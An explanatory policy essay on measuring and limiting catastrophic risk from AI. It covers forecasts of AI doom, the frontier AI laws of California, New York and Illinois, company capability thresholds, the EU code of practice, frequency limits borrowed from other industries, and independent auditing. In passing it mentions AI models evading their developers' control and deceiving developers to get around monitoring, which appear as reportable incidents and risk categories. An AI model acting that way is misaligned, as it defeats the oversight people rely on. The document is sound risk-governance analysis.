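Ezra Karger, who led the 2022 tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it is useful to track what forecasters expect because people will keep discussing these dangers. Economists have tracked inflation forecasts since the 1960s. A series of forecasts shows whether opinion has changed and whether people think a policy would help, even when the probabilities themselves are in doubt.

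Forecasters also have to define the outcome they mean before their forecasts can be plotted. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a probability of "maybe 20 percent" that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI would stop people in his audience from living normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as including death, enslavement and "collateral damage" in that outcome. The statement gives a date but no number of deaths, so it can't be placed on the horizontal axis. He had earlier put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı*, he acknowledged that these were subjective judgements.

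A band also shows disagreement that an average hides. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the middle half of the answers for extinction or extreme disempowerment ran from 1% to 25%.

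But even a wide band may not contain the true risk. Unlike the percentile curves of a reactor study, it shows only the range between two groups' opinions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the superforecasters are probably more accurate. She mainly concludes, though, that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", so they are weak evidence about the world.

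*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, explains why more effort may not improve the estimates. Analysts can estimate a probability from similar past cases, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. They can also derive one from a theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid on a known course, but no such theory exists for AI. The essay therefore regards the estimates as guesses that look like measurements. An October 2026 reissue with a new introduction, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, calls this a "facade of quantification". It objects to governments' use of these particular numbers, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that they can examine. It does not reject forecasting in general, and one of its two authors advises the institute's expert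 panel.

That is a strong argument against a rule that takes effect when a survey average passes 10%, but a weaker one for leaving the numbers out of the discussion. A government that allows a risky model to go on sale has also judged the danger to be low enough, usually without justifying the figure it implicitly relies on. *We're all going to die?*, a newsletter article by a political scientist, argues that treating these percentages like lottery odds creates "an illusion of precision", but that stating them is fine if everyone understands that they express personal confidence.

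A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal objects both to the numbers and to the focus on extinction. Its two authors, long-standing critics of predictions of environmental doom, want analysts to examine the actual paths to disaster and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims". They say the AI safety debate neglects plausible catastrophes in favour of far-fetched ones. Their example is a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause extinction, which ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions.

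This criticism applies much more to a single probability of doom than to a curve. An F-N diagram can include a nuclear war with a billion deaths without anyone first deciding whether it counts as existential. Event trees are also meant to provide the specific pathways the essay calls for. But the analyst still has to find a frequency for each branch, and for disasters on this scale that again means asking people what they believe.

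Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to defend because we can eventually check them against events, though this will be slow. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They thought that if this happens, there is a one in four chance that it will happen by 2031, which makes the chance of such an event by 2031 only about 15%. If none has happened by then, the experts will have no reason to revise their forecast by much.

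## AI laws and company frameworks: severity limits without frequency limits

Three American states have based their AI laws on an event of roughly that size. California's law of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

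California's definition doesn't include a frequency, so on an F-N diagram it would be a vertical line at 50 casualties. Britain's limit for chemical sites uses almost the same number of deaths but includes a frequency of one in 5,000 a year.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Apart from the casualty condition, the definition requires the model to have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A medical AI that mistakenly recommends the wrong dose to thousands of patients would probably fall outside the definition, however many of them died, and so would a hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each.

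New York's law uses the same wording and adds that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage (bill text, New York State Senate). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

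The texts give no sign that anyone derived the number 50 from a calculation of tolerable risk. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people. The $1 billion damage threshold stayed the same, so lowering the number to 50 raised the implied value of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million.

The likelihood standard also changed during drafting, but it still has no number. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York's earlier bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, a 10% risk of disaster would not have met that standard. "Foreseeable and material" can cover much smaller probabilities, but the laws don't specify how small, so one company might treat a yearly chance of one in 1,000 as material while another ignores anything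 below one in 20.

### Duties without a maximum risk

In all three states, the definition determines what large developers (more than $500 million in yearly revenue) have to write about. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they decide whether to release a model. California also requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The laws set no maximum probability of a catastrophe.

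New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation, such as hiding an incident or breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that promises strict limits therefore takes a legal risk that a company with vague limits avoids. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive to be vague, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the promises.

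The reporting rules may do more to supply the missing data on frequency. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These include events much smaller than a catastrophe as the laws define it, such as a loss of control that injures one person. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Such reports could serve the same purpose as the records of near misses that American nuclear analysts collected in the 1970s. But the agencies in California and New York will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively, and outsiders will need details to judge how close an incident came to a disaster.

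### What companies measure instead

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies took adequate precautions. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies could define these thresholds by estimated risk, by model capabilities or in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all chose capability thresholds, for skills such as helping to make weapons, hacking and acting autonomously. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds" at the time, although it specified neither a likelihood nor a severity of harm.

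*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that by 2025 the companies were using their thresholds in different ways. Meta's policy was to stop a release or further development if a model crossed a threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI required a specified set of stronger safeguards. Some frameworks, including those of Meta and OpenAI, also connected capabilities to scenarios of harm, but these scenarios mainly showed that a disaster was possible, not how likely it was.

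Anthropic and Google DeepMind also used safety cases for some risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some researchers want such a case to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level while the model is in use. The company would then have to state what level it accepts.

Capability thresholds have a practical advantage over forecasts because another laboratory can repeat a test, while a forecast for next year can be compared with only one outcome. But a test doesn't measure how many people want to misuse the model or how well their targets can defend themselves. Two companies could adopt the same threshold for hacking skills and face very different risks if one sells only to vetted customers and the other lets anyone download its model.

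### Both axes, in the provider's own units

The European Union's code of practice goes further than the American laws. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, it requires developers to estimate risk and compare the estimate with their criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, they must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it from the market. They must also justify a release in a report.

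An estimate may be a probability distribution, a score or a matrix. One of the code's examples combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, which could be a point on a frequency-consequence curve. Another combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". If one developer uses "unlikely" for anything below 5% and another for anything below 0.01%, the highest risks they permit with the same wording differ by a factor of 500.

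The code also requires a safety margin that covers improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. With a tenfold margin, for example, a developer that accepts a risk of one in 10,000 would have to show an estimate below one in 100,000. *Open Problems* finds that companies often leave such margins out.

### From a tolerable risk to a test score

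Koessler and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to harm and work out the capability level at which the risk would reach that limit. The company uses that level as its capability threshold for everyday decisions. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide which equipment all plants need.

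In a hypothetical example, a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model will enable a chemical attack with more than 50 casualties. Twenty groups attempt such an attack each year, and all would fail without AI. Experts estimate how often an attempt would succeed with help from models of different ability.

| Share of a chemistry test that the model solves | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of an attack |
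| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The company would set its capability threshold at 60%. It could still release a model that solves 80% of the test if its safeguards stopped at least nine in ten attempts. If there were 200 hostile groups instead of 20, even the weakest model would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know their models while governments have intelligence on attackers, so neither can fill in such a table well alone.

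Their strongest reason for starting from risk is that it ties the threshold to the harm that people outside the company would suffer. A company that sets capability thresholds directly may accept a hundred times more danger from hacking than from weapons without noticing. It may also set a threshold too low if it considers only whether harm is possible and ignores what would prevent it. Fixing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder to decide after the tests that the result was acceptable. And it lets the company choose the cheapest safeguards that work, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

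Critics of such limits compare AI developers to electricity producers, who can't foresee every use of electricity and aren't responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem and don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator could limit the rule to single events that cause large-scale harm, with no other company involved between the developer and the harm. The American laws partly do this by covering only single incidents to which the model materially contributed.

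A harder objection is that the estimates are unreliable. If the success rates in the table are ten times too low, the company will run a risk of one in 1,000 while its test results show that it complies. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A breach might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or to have outsiders run further tests.

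Capability thresholds don't avoid the problem. A company that sets a threshold at 60% without a table of its assumptions has also accepted some level of risk, but nobody can see which assumption to dispute.

### What has changed since 2024

When Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, no regulator used capability thresholds. Three states now require large developers to publish them, although the developers set the levels themselves. Risk models have also improved, as SaferAI's work on cybercrime shows. But *Open Problems*, published two years after the Koessler paper, still describes capability thresholds as the usual way to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

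It also finds that companies judge each danger separately and rarely explain how they would judge the total. As with the boxes of a risk matrix, a model can then meet every separate limit while its combined risk is much higher than anyone approved.

Other researchers doubt that the methods of older industries suit AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technology, and the cases become less useful when dangers are numerous and poorly understood. A well-argued case can then create false confidence, since it can't rule out a danger nobody thought of. Some proposals would extend thresholds to deception, discrimination and economic disruption, but critics question whether a violation of someone's rights can be measured on a scale. Their doubt is a good reason not to make a frequency limit the only rule, but it is a weak objection to a limit on mass deaths, because deaths can be counted.

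### Limits borrowed from other fields

Anyone who wants a frequency limit for AI can look at the limits engineers accept in other fields. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a survey posted on an internet forum, collects limits from fields as different as bridges and electronics. The table converts some of the survey's American figures into ordinary odds.

| Field | Event | Highest accepted probability |
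| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | Catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Hospitals | Sudden, widespread structural failure | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Nuclear power | Large radioactive release | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Bridges | Structural failure | 1 in 4,300 over 75 years |

The post concludes that most of these standards are strict enough that failures practically never happen, and that people should tolerate a much lower risk of human extinction than of a collapsing skyscraper. The second point is hard to dispute. Engineers found that the Citicorp Center in New York had a one in 16 chance of collapsing in any year, and they considered that risk unacceptable for an office building.

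The limits are hard to transfer, however, because they use different units. The aircraft limit is 10,000 times lower than the one for reactors, but it applies to an hour of flight instead of a year. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, it would allow one such failure every 20 years. An AI model has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. The unit could be a conversation, a day's use by all customers or the model's whole life.

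The fields in the table also had working designs when they adopted their limits, and engineers could calculate whether a design complied. No AI developer can show that its model has less than a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, so a law with that limit would in practice be a ban. A ban may be the right policy, but its supporters should defend it as a ban. The survey seems to take this danger into account, and it opposes rules that call for companies to provide "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

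Koessler and colleagues don't propose a number either. In their example of a risk threshold, criminals' chance of using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A developer that calculated its Compton constant, the probability of losing control of a powerful AI, would also need a limit to compare it with.

### Per release, per developer or for everyone

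A regulator has to decide which risks a limit covers before choosing the number. The American rules for rocket launches used to cap the risk to the public from debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulator replaced these caps with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three risks combined. The old caps added up to 90 in a million, so the total hardly changed. But the new rule allows a launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and none from gas or blast, which the old rule would have prohibited.

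A single limit on the total risk from AI would let a developer reduce that risk wherever doing so takes the least effort. Separate limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would be easier to check, because different experts could assess each danger. Each would have to be stricter than the single limit, since it would cover only part of the total risk.

The launch limit also applies to each launch separately, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. The next table shows how much this choice could matter for AI, using the British limit of one in 5,000. It assumes that five developers each make four releases a year, and that each release creates three separate dangers, all exactly at whatever limit applies.

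| The limit of 1 in 5,000 applies to | Total yearly risk |
| --- | --- |
| All developers together | 1 in 5,000 |
| Each developer | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each release | 1 in 250 |
| Each danger in each release | about 1 in 83 |

If the limit covers the whole industry, someone has to divide it among the developers. Equal shares would give each of the five developers one in 25,000. If a sixth company entered the market, the others would have to give up part of their shares or the total would rise. Shares in proportion to size would avoid penalizing the companies with the most customers, but would leave newcomers with almost nothing. If the regulator used a criterion line instead of a single point, two developers could change their result by merging, the inconsistency Evans and Verlander found in the British line.

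A rule that applies to releases would also start too late. *Open Problems* notes that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The period over which harm is counted also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit a company's planning, but point out that terrorists may need several years to build a biological weapon. An assessment that counts only the harm within a year of release would then give that risk as zero. Copies of a downloadable model may also remain in use long after the developer has stopped selling it, so a yearly limit would have to include old models as well as new ones.

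### Total risk or added risk

Criminals and terrorists were dangerous before AI, so it seems fair to hold a developer responsible only for the risk its model adds. Koessler and colleagues agree for such cases, but argue that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A model's added risk depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems* reports that companies use different ones. Some compare a new model with a world without it, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, a company can claim that its own adds almost no risk, and the competitor can then make the same claim about its next model.

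Suppose each new model may be at most 10% more dangerous than the best one already on sale. After 24 releases, the risk could be almost ten times as high even though every company has complied. A rule used by European transport regulators would prevent this by requiring each new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But if the existing risk is already too high, that rule would let it stay that high.

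The problem gets worse if companies can rely on forecasts of their competitors' behaviour. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless. A limit on the industry's total risk avoids this, but no single developer controls that total. A regulator could set both a ceiling for the industry and an absolute limit on the risk each release may add.

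### Deriving a limit from an activity's value

Most regulators have borrowed their limits from other industries, but shipping regulators calculated theirs. They divided the deaths in aviation by the industry's revenue, because aviation has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied the same ratio to ships:

tolerable deaths a year = (deaths in aviation / revenue of aviation) × revenue of shipping.

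Suppose, with invented numbers, that aviation causes one death per $2 billion of revenue and that the AI industry earns $200 billion a year. At the same rate, AI would be allowed to cause an average of 100 deaths a year. Dividing this average by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M, where M is the largest possible death toll, gives L for a criterion line with a slope of minus 1. If M is eight billion, the sum is about 23.4 and L is about 4.3.

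| Deaths in one accident | AI accidents allowed for the whole industry |
| --- | --- |
| 50 or more | once in 12 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 230 years |
| 1 million or more | once in 230,000 years |
| 8 billion | once in 1.9 billion years |

This line is about 430 times more lenient than the British one for a single chemical site. One advantage is that each developer's revenue determines its share of the limit. But if the industry's revenue doubled, the permitted frequency of every accident on the line would also double, including one that kills everyone. Few people would accept that higher revenue entitles AI companies to take a larger risk with everyone's lives.

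Revenue is also a poor measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues object that it may miss fundamental scientific advances, which would make the limit too strict. A model that a university gives away would get no allowance. However, customers and shareholders receive most of the benefit that revenue does measure, while people who never use AI share the danger. A regulator who counted only the benefits to non-users would arrive at a much lower limit.

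It also has to decide whether it is worse to set a limit too low, which may delay a medicine, or too high, which may permit a disaster. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. This supports a stricter limit for the bottom rows of the table than a line based on average deaths would give.

### Who would check the estimate

When a model's release depends on a risk estimate, the company that calculates the estimate has a reason to make it low. Koessler and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in AI risk estimates lets a company produce the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". Test results can also mislead if a company doesn't try hard to find out what its model can do. An outsider can run the test again with more effort, but has no comparable way to expose an optimistic guess about the number of terrorists.

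One remedy is to divide the estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one assessor could judge how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps to obtain the material, and others could judge the later steps, up to the release of the weapon. None of them would know the final result, but they would still know in which direction their employer would like them to err. If five assessors each reported half the probability they believed, the product would be 32 times too low.

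The state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. In New York and California, the statement must also have been reasonable to qualify for the exception. Almost any assumption about a disaster that has never happened has some defenders, and a developer that picks the most favourable of several defensible assumptions may therefore be safe from prosecution.

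Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the law regulates auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and requires publication of their reports. The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. They won't have to judge whether the risk the framework permits is tolerable, and the law sets no limit they could use to do so.

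Assessors' independence is also difficult to secure. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers have often chosen and paid their outside assessors and set the scope of the work, and have sometimes kept the power to block publication. Proposed remedies include a common fund to pay for audits, a regulator who assigns auditors in rotation and a legal right to publish critical findings. Assessors who can only send questions to a model and read the answers tend to miss dangers. Access to the model's inner workings would help, but it increases the risk that somebody steals the model.

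Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators may have to make their own estimates. Regulators would need the developer's calculation and their own intelligence on attackers to do this. In California, developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the complete versions for five years.
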